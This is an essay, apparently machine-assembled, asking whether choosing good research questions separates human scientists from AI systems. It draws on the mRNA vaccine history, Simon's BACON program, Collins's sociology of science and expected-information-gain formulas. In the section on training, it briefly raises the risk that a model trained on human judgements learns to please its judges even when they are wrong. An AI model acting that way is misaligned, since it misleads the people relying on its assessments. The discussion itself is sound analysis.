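# Posing good research questions: does it separate human scientists from AI systems?

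## What posing a research question involves, and what is claimed about AI

Scientific research usually starts from a research question, a question stated precisely enough for a study to answer. Scientists could pursue far more of these questions than they have time for, and choosing which to take up is called problem selection. AI systems now do much of the work that comes after that choice. They write research code and analyse data, and they have proved famous conjectures in mathematics. Many scientists think that knowing which questions are worth asking still separates a good scientist from a machine.

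### From an interest to a result

The research behind the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 is a convenient example because *Scientific background 2023* (2023), published with that year's Nobel Prize in medicine, describes each stage. Messenger RNA (mRNA) is the molecule that carries a gene's instructions to the cell's protein-building machinery. In the early 1990s Katalin Karikó, at the University of Pennsylvania, wanted to put laboratory-made mRNA into cells to make them produce a therapeutic protein. This was only an interest, since no single study could have settled it. It was also unfashionable. Vaccine researchers had first preferred DNA, which is more stable. When encouraging results in small animals failed to carry over to people, the field turned to engineered viruses as carriers, and many still thought mRNA too unstable for medicine.

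In the late 1990s Karikó teamed up with Drew Weissman, who wanted to develop a vaccine against HIV. They gave lab-made mRNA to dendritic cells, the immune cells that detect intruders and alert the rest of the system, and the mRNA activated them. This looked promising at first, because activated dendritic cells are better at activating the T cells that a vaccine needs. But it was also puzzling, because mammalian cells are full of mRNA that doesn't provoke this response. *Nobel Prize Lessons 2023* (2023), a set of teaching materials, gives the question that followed: why does mRNA from a laboratory stimulate the immune system when mRNA from mammalian cells does not?

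That question was still too broad for one experiment, so several smaller experiments narrowed it. Karikó and Weissman found that the lab-made material contained stray double-stranded RNA, which sets off an immune sensor called TLR3. With other colleagues, they found that a longer tail on the mRNA weakened one inflammatory signal but did not explain the whole effect. They also tried four RNA chains, each made of one repeated letter, and only the chain of U (uridine) provoked the cells. Transfer RNA, a different type of natural RNA, did not provoke them. According to *Innovation in the 21st century*, an account of Karikó's work, she suspected that this was because transfer RNA has many modified nucleosides, which are RNA letters with small chemical changes.

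The next question was whether modifying the letters of lab-made RNA, its nucleosides, would stop it from triggering the immune sensors. Karikó, Buckstein and colleagues (2005) pointed out in *Suppression of RNA recognition by Toll-like receptors* that nobody had tested this. They made RNA with one of five modified nucleosides, added it to dendritic cells and measured the inflammatory response, using natural RNA from bacteria and from more complex organisms for comparison. All five modifications let the RNA escape two of the sensors, TLR7 and TLR8, but only the three that alter uridine, including pseudouridine, abolished the activation of the dendritic cells. Recognising that this could make mRNA usable as a medicine took a further step of interpretation, which few people made. Beale notes in *Bursectomised Chickens, and Other Breakthroughs* that the paper did not appear in any of the top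 three journals and that Karikó's university demoted her and then let her go.

This work involved at least two choices of problem. Karikó stayed with mRNA while the field backed its rivals, and the pair tried to remove the inflammation when they could have kept it as a benefit for vaccines. Researchers call the judgement behind such choices research taste. It guides open-ended decisions when no rule gives the right answer. *TastyBench*, a test of this judgement in language models, separates out strategic taste, which covers choosing problems and noticing which anomalies deserve study. Once the problem is chosen, experimental taste covers designing experiments, such as the side-by-side comparison of five modifications, and interpreting the results. Technical skill is competence at tasks whose output someone can check, such as synthesising the RNA, measuring the inflammatory signals, running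 statistics, coding and finding the relevant literature.

Psychologists divide the early part into smaller steps. *Scientific Impact and Its Role in Scientific Reasoning* treats recognising that a problem exists, defining it and representing it as distinct mental processes, none of which has a guaranteed answer. A doctor who sees patients with fevers and some symptoms that fit no known illness has recognised a problem. Defining it involves working out whether it is a new virus or an unusual form of an old one.

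In practice the stages overlap. The sharpest form of Karikó's question depended on what transfer RNA had done in the laboratory, so some execution (carrying out a study and writing up its results) came before the question. In *How To Choose a Good Scientific Problem*, the biologist Alon (2009) thinks that in most projects a researcher sets out from A towards B, experiments stop working, assumptions fail, and in the confusion a new problem C turns up that may be better than B. A test in which scientists or models write down questions without doing experiments first leaves out this route to a good question, a limitation that many existing tests share.

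### What makes a question good

Scientists usually want a question to be important, tractable and new, and its answer to open up further work. Few questions meet all four criteria.

Alon's essay uses a graph to deal with the conflict between importance and tractability. One axis is feasibility, measured by, for example, the expected time to finish. The other is interest, the increase in knowledge that the project should bring. If problem A is both more feasible and more interesting than problem B, the scientist rules out B. The remaining problems form a Pareto front, where choosing a more interesting problem means accepting a less feasible one. The choice among them depends on how the scientist weighs the two. Alon would give a new graduate student something easy, to build confidence, and a postdoc something both feasible and interesting, because time is short. The head of a new laboratory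 might take on a grand challenge that divides into many good smaller projects.

The mathematician Richard Hamming treated tractability as part of importance. In his 1986 talk *You and Your Research*, printed as Hamming (2008), he said that time travel, teleportation and antigravity were not important problems, despite the enormous consequences of solving any of them, because nobody had a reasonable way to attack them. On this view, a question can become important as soon as a new method arrives. Its importance also depends on who is asking, since a laboratory with the right technique can attack a problem that others can't.

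Novelty conflicts with importance in a different way. *Search strategies along the academic lifecycle* explains that scientists competing for reputation can more easily be first in a small niche, but fewer peers there will care about the result. *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs* distinguishes interest from novelty, importance and feasibility, and notes that a novel idea can be too obscure to engage anyone.

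Of these, what a question will lead to is the hardest to judge beforehand. Beale's other example is a 1956 paper reporting that chickens without an organ called the bursa of Fabricius failed to produce an antibody response. *Science* rejected the paper, *Poultry Science* published it, and it led to the discovery of the cells that make antibodies. Anyone scoring research questions by expert opinion at the time would have given this one a low score.

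Young scientists get little practice at posing research questions. FEBS Network's *Thinking as a scientist* describes how they first learn techniques, usually while working on a question that a supervisor provides. Its author recalls bringing his own supervisor some striking images of cells after various treatments. The supervisor asked why he had done the experiment, and he had no answer. The essay recommends a "so what" test, in which scientists ask why the field should care about the result.

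Experienced scientists disagree about what makes a research question good. Alon calls the interest of a problem subjective and personal, and the microbiologist Kolter (2024), in *Asking a question*, says the same of the choice of questions generally, but insists that the research itself should be objective. This disagreement makes it hard to compare people with machines, because the comparison needs a standard for a good question.

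### How language models learn, and what an agent is

The AI systems at issue are mostly large language models, which developers train in stages. The first stage adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing. People then compare pairs of answers, and developers adjust the model towards the kind people prefer, often using a reward model, a second model that predicts those preferences. Developers also set tasks with a verifiable reward, a training signal from an automatic check such as a passed test or a correct final answer. Mol (2026), in *How to be a scientist in the age of AI*, credits this last kind of training with the rapid progress in programming and mathematics. An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, so that it can search papers, write and run code, read the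 results and choose its next step.

### Where the claim comes from

The idea that asking questions matters more than answering them is much older than these AI systems. Its best-known wording comes from Albert Einstein and Leopold Infeld's *The Evolution of Physics* (1938). In a passage that Today in Science History reproduces, they argue that stating a problem well is often more important than solving it, because the solution may require only "mathematical or experimental skill". They give no evidence for this view, and it leaves little room for experimental taste, which was a large part of what Karikó and Weissman needed.

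A study of art students offers some evidence, though limited. In 1964 the psychologists Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi began watching 31 students who each had an hour to choose from 27 objects, arrange them and draw a still life. Sawyer describes the study in *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity*. About half the students quickly settled on an arrangement and spent the hour developing it. The others kept handling objects, rearranging them and starting again, some for as long as 50 minutes. Art critics found the work of these explorers more original. Five years after graduation, the researchers traced 27 of the students. The explorers had done far better as artists, while eight of the 11 who had explored least had left art. Csikszentmihalyi concluded that formulating problems seems to be "a faculty of a different order" from solving them.

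A study of 31 art students is a small basis for so large a claim. The students chose how to work, so ambition or talent could explain both the exploring and the later success. Each student also found and solved their own problem within the hour, rather than finding one for someone else to solve. The study gives some reason to think that spending time on finding a problem helps. It does not show that finding and solving problems draw on separate abilities, and it has no bearing on whether a machine could have either.

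Dan Cohen, a historian, applied the idea to AI after trying the history section of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 3,000 very hard questions for testing AI models. Only 16 were about history, and he got one right. In *Asking Good Questions Is Harder Than Giving Great Answers*, Cohen (2025) objects that such exams score answers, whereas doctoral research depends more on asking distinctive questions. One of his examples is a book that began with the question of why concert audiences, once rowdy, fell silent. He leaves open whether AI could ever produce a question like that.

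Michael Levitt, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, went further in October 2026, telling a conference that AI has the answers and people need to pose the questions (吴, 2026, *人工智能拥有答案，而人类需要提出好问题*, *Science and Technology Daily*). He compares research to ants looking for food, where perhaps one path in hundreds leads anywhere, and says AI makes each attempt faster and cheaper. He concludes that a good question is now worth more than the ability to investigate it, and that the best scientists will be those who ask the best questions, each leading a team of AI agents.

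This probably overstates how easy execution has become. Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, describes a study in which Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain. The researchers reported saving about seven hours a week with AI, yet nearly half had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. For those researchers, testing is the bottleneck. Levitt could reply that a longer backlog makes it more important to choose well from it. That seems right, but it would mean that the scarce ability is selecting among questions more than coming up with them.

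### Three claims that need different evidence

"People need to pose the questions" can mean at least three things.

The claim can mean that current AI systems pose worse questions than good scientists do. Researchers can test this by having both produce questions for the same field and judging them blind, or by having both pick the better of two proposals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used the second method with AI safety proposals and found that models did worse than human researchers. But picking the better of two proposals is only part of the ability, and any such result dates quickly as new models appear. It also matters who chose the question. The microbiologist José Penadés gave a Google system a question that his team had already answered but not published, and it produced their hypothesis. He was impressed, but he had supplied the question himself, and he told Quanta Magazine,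 in *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?*, that he did not know whether a machine could ask a very good one.

A much stronger claim is that no system of this type could ever do it. Axios' *AI's taste test* (2026) reports that some AI optimists and some critics agree that nobody can teach taste to a machine, although taste in that story is partly about well-made slides and documents. No number of failures by today's models can prove the claim, so it needs an argument from how the models learn, for instance that no automatic check exists for the worth of a question. A single system that regularly chose first-rate questions without a person steering it would refute the claim. Training experiments are also relevant, because if a model chooses better after training on scientists' past choices, the obstacle is at least partly a shortage of the right data. The physicist Mario Krenn,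 who builds programs that design experiments, told Quanta that he finds it very difficult to see how they could arrive at a paradigm shift. He is still optimistic, partly because nobody fully understands how people do it either.

The remaining claim is that people should choose the questions even if machines could choose them well. No benchmark can settle this, because it is about what science is for. Someone who agrees with Alon that a good project is a form of self-expression has a reason to keep choosing, however well machines score. Evidence about consequences still matters. When Krenn invited the Earth scientist Ana Bastos to rate research ideas from an AI system, she declined, and told him that speeding up the supply of such ideas would tend to make science less disruptive, less human and less diverse. Some evidence supports the worry about diversity. 虎嗅网's *AI for Science最难学会的，是换一个问题*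 (2026) describes a *Nature* study of 41.3 million papers, which found that scientists who use AI tools publish more, while the range of topics that science collectively covers shrinks by 4.63% as AI use spreads. But the study measured the use of AI tools in general and did not isolate cases in which a machine had picked the topic. Its result may be as much evidence about the incentives of the people using the tools as about what would happen if AI systems chose the questions.

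## Arguments over whether choosing problems differs in kind from solving them

Levitt's division of labour, in which AI has the answers and people pose the questions, can be permanent only if choosing a problem is a different kind of work from solving one. If choosing is merely harder, or if AI has had less training in it, the division will keep shifting. Researchers argued about this decades before large language models, and much of their evidence comes from the history of science.

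### The easy problem and the hard problem

The best-developed case for a difference in kind is Battleday and Gershman's *Artificial intelligence for science* (2024). They call solving a specified problem the "easy problem" of science. To specify a problem, a scientist names the inputs (say, a protein's sequence of amino acids), the outputs (its three-dimensional shape) and a way of scoring an output against the truth (how far each amino acid is from where it should be). An optimisation program can then start work, given enough data. "Easy" describes only the form of the problem, since solving it may take years of engineering. The "hard problem" is writing the specification, which requires deciding which phenomena a theory should explain and which constraints it must respect. Scientists usually revise both several times, because the theory contradicts itself or turns out to explain more than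 they expected.

Their most recent case is AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. The original protein-folding problem was how a chain of amino acids moves into its final shape. AlphaFold2's developers chose instead to predict the final shape from the sequence, because sequence data was abundant and neural networks could use it. This human choice made the program's success possible, but it left scientists still without a model of the folding itself, which would help with proteins that have few known relatives.

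Simon, Langley and Bradshaw (1981), in *Scientific Discovery as Problem Solving*, take the opposite view. They accept that scientists often have vague goals. It is hard to say what Darwin was looking for, beyond a way to order confusing data. But they argue that large problems break down into smaller ones, which scientists solve the way people solve puzzles. They mainly use heuristic search, which means trying a candidate, seeing how good it is and changing it in a direction that looks promising. The evidence offered is a set of programs that rediscovered famous laws this way.

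The best-known program is BACON, which was tested on data like those Johannes Kepler might have had about the planets. It looks for quantities that stay constant. If two quantities rise together, it calculates their ratio. If one rises as the other falls, it calculates their product. It then treats the result as a new column of data and repeats the search.

| Planet | Distance from Sun, D (Earth = 1) | Period, P (days) | D/P × 1,000 | D²/P × 1,000 | D³/P² × 1,000,000 |
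|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 88.0 | 4.40 | 1.70 | 7.50 |
| Venus | 0.722 | 224.2 | 3.22 | 2.33 | 7.50 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 365.3 | 2.74 | 2.74 | 7.50 |
| Mars | 1.525 | 687.6 | 2.22 | 3.38 | 7.50 |
| Jupiter | 5.209 | 4,340.5 | 1.20 | 6.25 | 7.50 |
| Saturn | 9.543 | 10,765.3 | 0.89 | 8.46 | 7.50 |

A planet's distance from the sun (D) and its orbital period (P) rise together, so BACON computes D/P. This ratio falls as D rises, so the program multiplies the two to get D²/P. That rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies D²/P by D/P to get D³/P², which is the same for every planet, as Kepler's third law states. The rules contain nothing about planets, and with a few additions the program also used them to find Ohm's law, the ideal gas law and several laws of nineteenth-century chemistry.

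An obvious objection is that people chose the columns. "Distance from the Sun" is a useful heading only to someone who already thinks that the planets go round the Sun, and someone also chose to leave out the planets' colour and brightness. Battleday and Gershman make this point with STAHLp, a later program that Donald Rose and Pat Langley built to account for the discovery of oxygen. Chemists of the time thought that burning or heating a metal released a substance called phlogiston. STAHLp starts with two premises: that mercury consists of calx of mercury (now called mercury oxide) and phlogiston, and that calx of mercury consists of mercury and a colourless gas. These contradict each other, and the simplest repair is to add the gas to the mercury side of the first premise.

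But most chemists in continental Europe didn't think air could take part in chemical reactions, so they could not have written "oxygen" into such an equation. Many also thought matter could dissipate into nothing, so they would not have seen a contradiction in an equation that failed to balance. Antoine Lavoisier had to bring air into chemistry, measure it before and after reactions, and insist that the weights add up. STAHLp starts with the results of that work.

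Simon's best reply, a few years later, was an account of where problems come from. In *The Scientist as Problem Solver*, Simon (1987) recalls studying, as a student in 1935, how Milwaukee divided its recreation budget between maintaining playgrounds and paying people to lead activities. Economics had taught him that the last dollar spent on each should bring the same return. He saw no sign that anyone was deciding this way, and he couldn't see how they could, because nobody knew how to weigh better leaders against better-kept playgrounds. This led him to ask how people reason when they can't calculate the best choice, a question he worked on for the next 52 years. On his account, a problem appears when an observation contradicts a trained expectation, and there is nothing mysterious about that. KEKADA, a program he wrote with Deepak Kulkarni to simulate Hans Krebs's discovery of how the body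 makes urea, works on the same principle. When a result departs from its prediction, it searches for an explanation.

This is a much better answer than BACON, but it is incomplete, because scientists meet far more surprises than they can follow up. Another student with the same training might have decided that Milwaukee's officials were simply bad at budgeting. Treating their behaviour as a problem for economics took strategic taste, and Simon admits that he and Kulkarni had not worked out what KEKADA would need in order to do the same. Simon also chose this example himself, half a century after the event. Liu (1996) credits him with taking problem finding into account even in BACON, but the problems BACON generates are small ones, such as which two columns to combine next.

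Simon and his co-authors accepted in 1981 that until a discovery program found something wholly new, critics could say that its programmers had given it the answer. Programs have since made many new discoveries. *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* (Krenn and Champion, 2026) describes one program that designed more than a dozen gravitational-wave detectors, all in theory more sensitive than the designs that hundreds of researchers had developed over two or three decades. But people had told the program to look for sensitive detectors, so its success doesn't settle whether choosing problems differs in kind from solving them.

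The two sides disagree less than their labels suggest. Battleday and Gershman think the hard problem is within reach of machines. They break it into steps and want psychologists to study how scientists carry them out, so that engineers can build systems that do the same, at first with about the independence of a new graduate student. Their history shows that people gave these programs their problems, but not that choosing a problem requires something other than search. It also shows that a search needs a way to rank its options, and that nobody has written one down for problems. They think such a ranking includes social, aesthetic and practical considerations, which graduate students learn from a good supervisor. The other arguments are largely about where a machine could get this ranking.

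### Whether a machine can join the conversation

In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language* (2026), the sociologist Harry Collins thinks that scientists learn how to choose problems from one another. He accepts that computers can make discoveries in what he calls a closed space, where people have already fixed the rules or cleaned the data. His examples are chess, protein folding and mathematical problems, along with molecular biology, where he thinks scientists no longer disagree about the basic entities. At the frontier, in his view, scientists still have to agree on what to look for and what counts as a result. They do this as a community, inventing new language for problems nobody foresaw. He thinks a language belongs to a group, since nobody spoke English before there were English speakers, and that a model trained on text can imitate the group's language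 extremely well but does not take part in making it.

Molecular biologists might dispute the description of their field. Researchers disagreed for years over whether mRNA could ever be a medicine, which was a disagreement about what was worth looking for.

Collins's evidence that the important knowledge is unwritten is stronger. He sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper that challenged the standard design of their detectors, and asked whether they would follow it up. A physics professor had written it, and one recipient called it professionally done, but they all decided to ignore it. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, list the reasons: the physicists had never heard of the journal or the author, something about the style was off, and it looked like one more attack on relativity, a genre they considered outdated. Almost none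 of this is written down. Similarly, an early type of laser failed for many people who built it from circuit diagrams. It worked for those who copied a successful group and mounted a heavy capacitor upside down above the electrode, which kept one wire short, and they could get this right without knowing why it mattered.

Collins and Thorne also ran a small test in April 2025, using a version of the Monty Hall puzzle set after an apocalypse. In the standard puzzle, a contestant picks one of three boxes, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and the contestant doubles the chance of winning a car by switching. Asked whether the contestant should switch in the new version, all 20 language models said yes, the standard answer. Fourteen people replied, but the researchers discarded four of them, including one who wrote only "yes" and one who wrote only that the contestant shouldn't change. The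 remaining ten all raised the possibility that a survivor would rather have the goat. These exclusions weaken the result, and the puzzle has little to do with problem selection. Because Collins and Thorne expect models to get the puzzle right once people have discussed it online, a later success would not count against their argument. A fairer test would be to give models new, unpublished puzzles every year and check whether they still fail at the same rate.

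An AI agent that runs experiments would meet part of Collins's condition, because it would have to separate data from noise for itself, which he says BACON never did. But an agent alone in an automated laboratory would still belong to no community. One that joined a research group's meetings and message threads would come closer, especially since Collins and Thorne count emails and texts as conversation when the people already know each other. They consider this case and think the agent would still need an apprenticeship in physics as a whole, with exposure to the right groups in the right order. Collins has spent 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists and still can't make all of their judgements, because he never served such an apprenticeship.

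That condition is demanding but not impossible, and Collins and Thorne say the potential to meet it is there. They worry that meeting it would be dangerous, because nobody could control what a model absorbed from so much speech. Today's systems may have a more basic handicap as apprentices. Battleday and Gershman point out that what a model picks up during a conversation is separate from what training builds into its weights, the internal numbers that store what it has learned. They leave it to further research whether such a model can keep learning and revising its ideas as a scientist does. The demand for new language may be easier to meet. If no individual controls a language, no human scientist invents one alone. A scientist proposes a word or a distinction, and it becomes part of the language when colleagues start using it. Collins's account of language doesn't rule out colleagues adopting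 a machine's suggestion in the same way.

Belonging to a research community isn't enough to choose good problems either. Katalin Karikó belonged to hers, and for years its shared view of what was worth pursuing gave her reason to abandon her work on mRNA.

### What training rewards

Another argument is that training should improve models at solving problems much faster than at choosing them. With a verifiable reward, a model can attempt thousands of mathematics problems in a day and learn from the score on each. The worth of a research question can't be scored this way, because someone has to pursue the question first and its value may take decades to appear, as it did with the chicken research that led to the discovery of antibody-producing cells. Results are also a noisy measure of a question's worth, since a good question can fail through a badly run experiment and a dull one can win citations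 by being fashionable. Questions that nobody pursued have no results to learn from.

This seems to fit what has happened. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan described a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They still expect AI to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. The gap can widen while AI improves at both kinds of task, as long as it improves faster at the verifiable ones.

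The argument is therefore a reason to expect a lag, but not to expect that machines will never choose well, because the signal is late and noisy rather than absent. Learning from a noisy signal takes more data. If one way of choosing questions improved how projects turn out by a tenth of a standard deviation over another, the usual statistical formula implies that an experimenter would need about 1,600 finished projects chosen each way to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. No laboratory could run that many, but the scientific literature contains tens of millions of papers, and enough time has passed to see how the older ones turned out. This record is biased, since it includes only questions that somebody thought worth pursuing and managed to publish, but it still contains a good deal of information.

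People also learn from weak signals. A scientist might finish a few dozen projects in a career, far too few to learn good judgement from outcomes alone. Students learn most of their judgement from supervisors, who tell them that an idea is dull or has been done well before any outcome is known. Developers can similarly train models on human judgements, as they already do for qualities such as tone that no automatic check can measure. The risk is that the model learns to please the judges even when they are wrong, as an expert panel in 1956 might well have been about the chicken research.

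The length of the lag probably depends on the field. In machine learning, an agent can run a small study and find out within hours whether the question led anywhere, while in ecology or medicine it may have to wait years. If the training argument is right, models should learn to choose well first in fields where studies are quick and cheap. A model that chose equally well in slow fields would suggest that the skill transfers between fields.

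### Good students and rebels

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, argues in *The Einstein AI Model* (2025) that developers train and test models much as schools test pupils, using difficult questions with known answers. He thinks this produces obliging assistants that fill in gaps in existing knowledge, which is the wrong training for a scientist. He recalls getting top marks throughout his education, then finding that he was a mediocre researcher. He had been good at predicting the answers his teachers expected, but research required him to ask whether the accepted answer might be wrong. He gives the example of Copernicus, who had to contradict everything he had learned, the equivalent of a model's training data.

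This could happen because, as Collins and Thorne note, a really new idea barely appears in the written record, so a system that works from the statistics of text will tend to rate it as unlikely. They cite a test by the writer Nikhil Anand, who told GPT-4o that someone had put a dead cat in a box with a radioactive isotope, and asked for the probability that the cat was alive a day later. The model answered 50%, as in the Schrödinger's cat thought experiment. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, so this error is weak evidence about current models.

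*LLMs can't jump* (2026), a position paper from Google DeepMind, reaches a stronger conclusion by a similar route. It distinguishes deduction and induction from abduction, which means inventing a cause to explain a surprising result. Einstein did this by imagining physical situations and how they would feel, when no text contained the axioms he needed. According to the paper, language models are structurally incapable of this kind of abduction. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might* reports researcher Tom Zahavy's suggestion that AI systems could get around this limit by intervening in simulated worlds, for instance by cutting a lift's cable to see what happens. If that worked, the limit would apply only to systems trained just on text.

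Wolf's diagnosis is plausible for models that developers have trained to please their users. But their obedience comes partly from that training, which developers can change. The detector-design program searched for designs that scored well in physics calculations, not ones that would please a person, and several of its designs still puzzled the physicists after half a year of analysis.

A more serious difficulty is that challenging accepted ideas is easy, and most challenges are wrong. The physicists who ignored the fringe paper had to judge which challenges deserved their time. They knew this was a risk, and one of them mentioned the danger of missing an unknown Einstein. Questioning everything would not help a model make that judgment. Simon and colleagues argue that routine science resembles the work of experts, who recognise a problem and apply a known method, while revolutionary science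 resembles the work of novices, who have to try things and backtrack because no method exists yet. Machines can do far more trial and error than people can, so if Simon and colleagues are right, the difficulty for machines lies in recognising when something they have tried is worth keeping.

### Curiosity as something to engineer

Krenn and Champion, a physicist and a philosopher, propose a new field, the philosophy of autonomous science, which would define curiosity, surprise, interest, creativity and similar traits as quantities that a computer can calculate and maximise. They want the definitions to apply equally to people and machines, so that nobody rules out a machine simply because it isn't human.

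Some of this already works in simple settings. Programs that play video games often struggle because points are rare. Researchers gave some programs an extra reward for actions whose consequences the program could not yet predict, and these programs learned to play many games without using the score. This resembles curiosity, but such a program may get stuck watching random static, which is never predictable. The example for creativity is Chef Watson, an IBM program that invented recipes. It calculated novelty from how much a new dish would change the overall pattern of known recipes, and usefulness from how pleasant it predicted people would find the flavours. It then looked for dishes that did well on both, and chefs judged many of the results novel and pleasant.

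The programme's best evidence comes from Krenn's own work on quantum experiments. His programs kept finding experimental designs that took weeks to understand, and he realised that he could not say what understanding was. According to the philosopher Henk de Regt, scientists understand a theory when they can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing the full calculation. Krenn's group turned this definition directly into a useful algorithm, Theseus, which represents each design as a simplified graph, so that a physicist can usually see at once why it works and apply the idea elsewhere. But Theseus improved the physicists' understanding, and Krenn and Champion say that the definition is hard to apply to AI itself, since it depends on not performing exact calculations.

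Interest, the trait that matters most for choosing problems, has proved harder. Psychologists say people find something interesting when they judge it to be new and complex but think they could come to understand it. Krenn and Champion have more than 4,000 ratings of AI-generated ideas by senior scientists, but still can't explain what makes an idea interesting. They also raise Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once someone tries to maximise it. For example, a program rewarded for surprising results could learn to produce results that are merely strange.

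Battleday and Gershman could object that whoever writes the formula for curiosity has solved the hard problem for the machine. That is true of a formula for one project, but the objection is much less convincing against a general drive that leads a system to problems its designers never thought of. Human scientists didn't choose their own curiosity either, yet we credit them with their questions, not evolution or their supervisors. The programme is still mostly a list of open questions, so it can't show that machines will acquire good strategic taste, but it does make it harder to argue that no machine could have it.

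### Who ought to choose

*AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) says that framing meaningful questions "remains deeply human", even as AI explores possibilities on an industrial scale. This could be a claim about what AI can do or about who should choose the questions.

Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, defend only the claim that people ought to choose research problems. They assume that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than people at the core tasks of science. They argue that people would still lose something by handing science over, because one indispensable aim of science is for people to understand the world together, durably and for their own ends. An oracle that correctly answered every question would provide knowledge without understanding, and someone would still have to decide what to ask it.

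From this they derive a two-part test for whether scientists may delegate a task to AI. Under the first part, human understanding, scientists as a group must still be able to give reasons for the results, answer objections to them and challenge them, without losing the skills this takes. The second part, human direction, requires that accountable people judge which questions matter and what the findings mean for people. The public and its institutions set the goals and priorities, and researchers make the scientific decisions within them.

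The two parts, understanding and direction, can give different results. Software that screens thousands of papers for a review passes both, as long as the researchers do the synthesis themselves. The gravitational-wave detectors that nobody could explain would fall short on understanding, although people had set the goal. Scientists could still use them, but the paper reporting them should describe the result as verified but not yet understood. A system that picked a laboratory's next research question would fail on direction, even if the laboratory understood everything that followed. The system could suggest questions, but a named researcher would have to choose among them.

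Heidari and Mohseni think a community partly works out what it cares about by arguing over its research priorities. They grant, for the sake of argument, the objection that a sufficiently good AI would know what people value and could choose questions for them, perhaps more fairly than today's funders do. But they compare this to an election. Even if a machine could predict the result with certainty, announcing the winner would not replace the vote, because the winner's authority comes from citizens deliberating and voting.

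This is why no capability result can refute their argument. A benchmark on which AI chose better questions than every living scientist would only confirm what they assumed at the outset. To reject their conclusion, someone has to dispute the values behind it, for instance by arguing that curing diseases sooner matters more than understanding the cures. They take that objection seriously and would allow people to use a treatment that works before anyone knows why. In exceptional emergencies, they would also suspend the requirement of understanding for the research itself, provided the decision is democratic. They leave open whether people should share the direction of research with AI systems that could one day answer for their decisions as scientists do.

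The comparison with elections fits political questions, such as how much a country spends on vaccines, better than decisions a few researchers make, such as whether to keep working on mRNA when colleagues prefer DNA. Open deliberation in the 1990s would probably have gone against Karikó. Heidari and Mohseni can answer that they leave such decisions to researchers and let communities delegate only routine ones. But a choice that looks routine may turn out to matter enormously, and then accountability is the only argument for having humans make it, since by assumption the machine would have chosen better.

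They also acknowledge that nobody can see whether a researcher really chose a question or just accepted the one an AI ranked first. They therefore ask that the named researcher be able to give reasons for the choice and have real authority to reject the AI's proposals. If those proposals became reliably better than people's own, rejecting them would start to look irresponsible, and researchers might keep that authority but hardly ever use it.

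## Formal measures of how much a question is worth asking

A program that searched for research questions would need to score them before anyone knew the answers. Statisticians have had a way to score experiments in advance since 1956, when Dennis Lindley proposed running the one expected to yield the most information. As *Optimal experimental design* (2024) explains, he measured information as Claude Shannon did, by how much it reduces uncertainty.

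### Counting bits

The unit of uncertainty is the bit, and the amount of uncertainty is called entropy. If a scientist gives each hypothesis i a probability pᵢ, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Two equally likely hypotheses have an entropy of 1 bit, the same as a coin toss. If one of them is 99% likely, the entropy is only 0.08 bits. Nobody knows an experiment's result beforehand, so the scientist works out how likely each result is and how much uncertainty it would leave, then takes the average. The expected information gain, as Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023) define it in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, is the difference between the uncertainty now and that average:

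EIG(x) = H(θ) − Σ p(y | x) H(θ | y, x)

Here θ is whatever the scientist wants to know, x is the experiment, and the sum runs over its possible results y.

An experiment to test two rival hypotheses, A and B, might come out positive 90% of the time if A is true and 10% of the time if B is true. Its score depends on what the scientist believed at the start.

| | A and B equally likely | A already 99% likely |
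|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty beforehand | 1 bit | 0.081 bits |
| Chance of a positive result | 50% | 89.2% |
| Probability of A after a positive result | 90% | 99.9% |
| Probability of A after a negative result | 10% | 91.7% |
| Average uncertainty afterwards | 0.469 bits | 0.056 bits |
| Expected information gain | 0.53 bits | 0.025 bits |

The same experiment yields about 21 times as much information when the hypotheses are evenly matched. In the right-hand column, a negative result would raise the scientist's uncertainty to 0.41 bits, but it is rare enough that the average uncertainty still falls.

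In *BED-LLM*, Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) used this score to pick questions for a language model playing 20 Questions, a game in which one player guesses what the other has in mind. The model lists people who fit the answers so far, proposes several questions and predicts each person's answer to them. In their illustration, asking whether the person is European gains 0.80 bits, because it splits the list evenly and has a clear answer for nearly everyone. Asking whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal gains only 0.01 bits. Both answers are hard to predict, but the second would be hard to predict even for someone who knew who the person was, so it rules out almost nobody.

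Choosing questions by this score raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points compared with asking the model directly for its next question. Without help, even GPT-4o became confident too early and kept guessing people earlier answers had ruled out. Newer models may need less help, but the experiment shows that a formula can supply some of the judgement a model lacks, at least in a game with a fixed goal.

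### Weighing an answer by the decisions it would change

Information gain ignores what the answer is for. The value of information, a measure from decision theory, is how much better off someone can expect to be by choosing after hearing the answer instead of choosing now:

VOI(x) = Σ p(y | x) maxₐ E[U(a) | y] − maxₐ E[U(a)]

The letter a stands for an available choice and U for its payoff.

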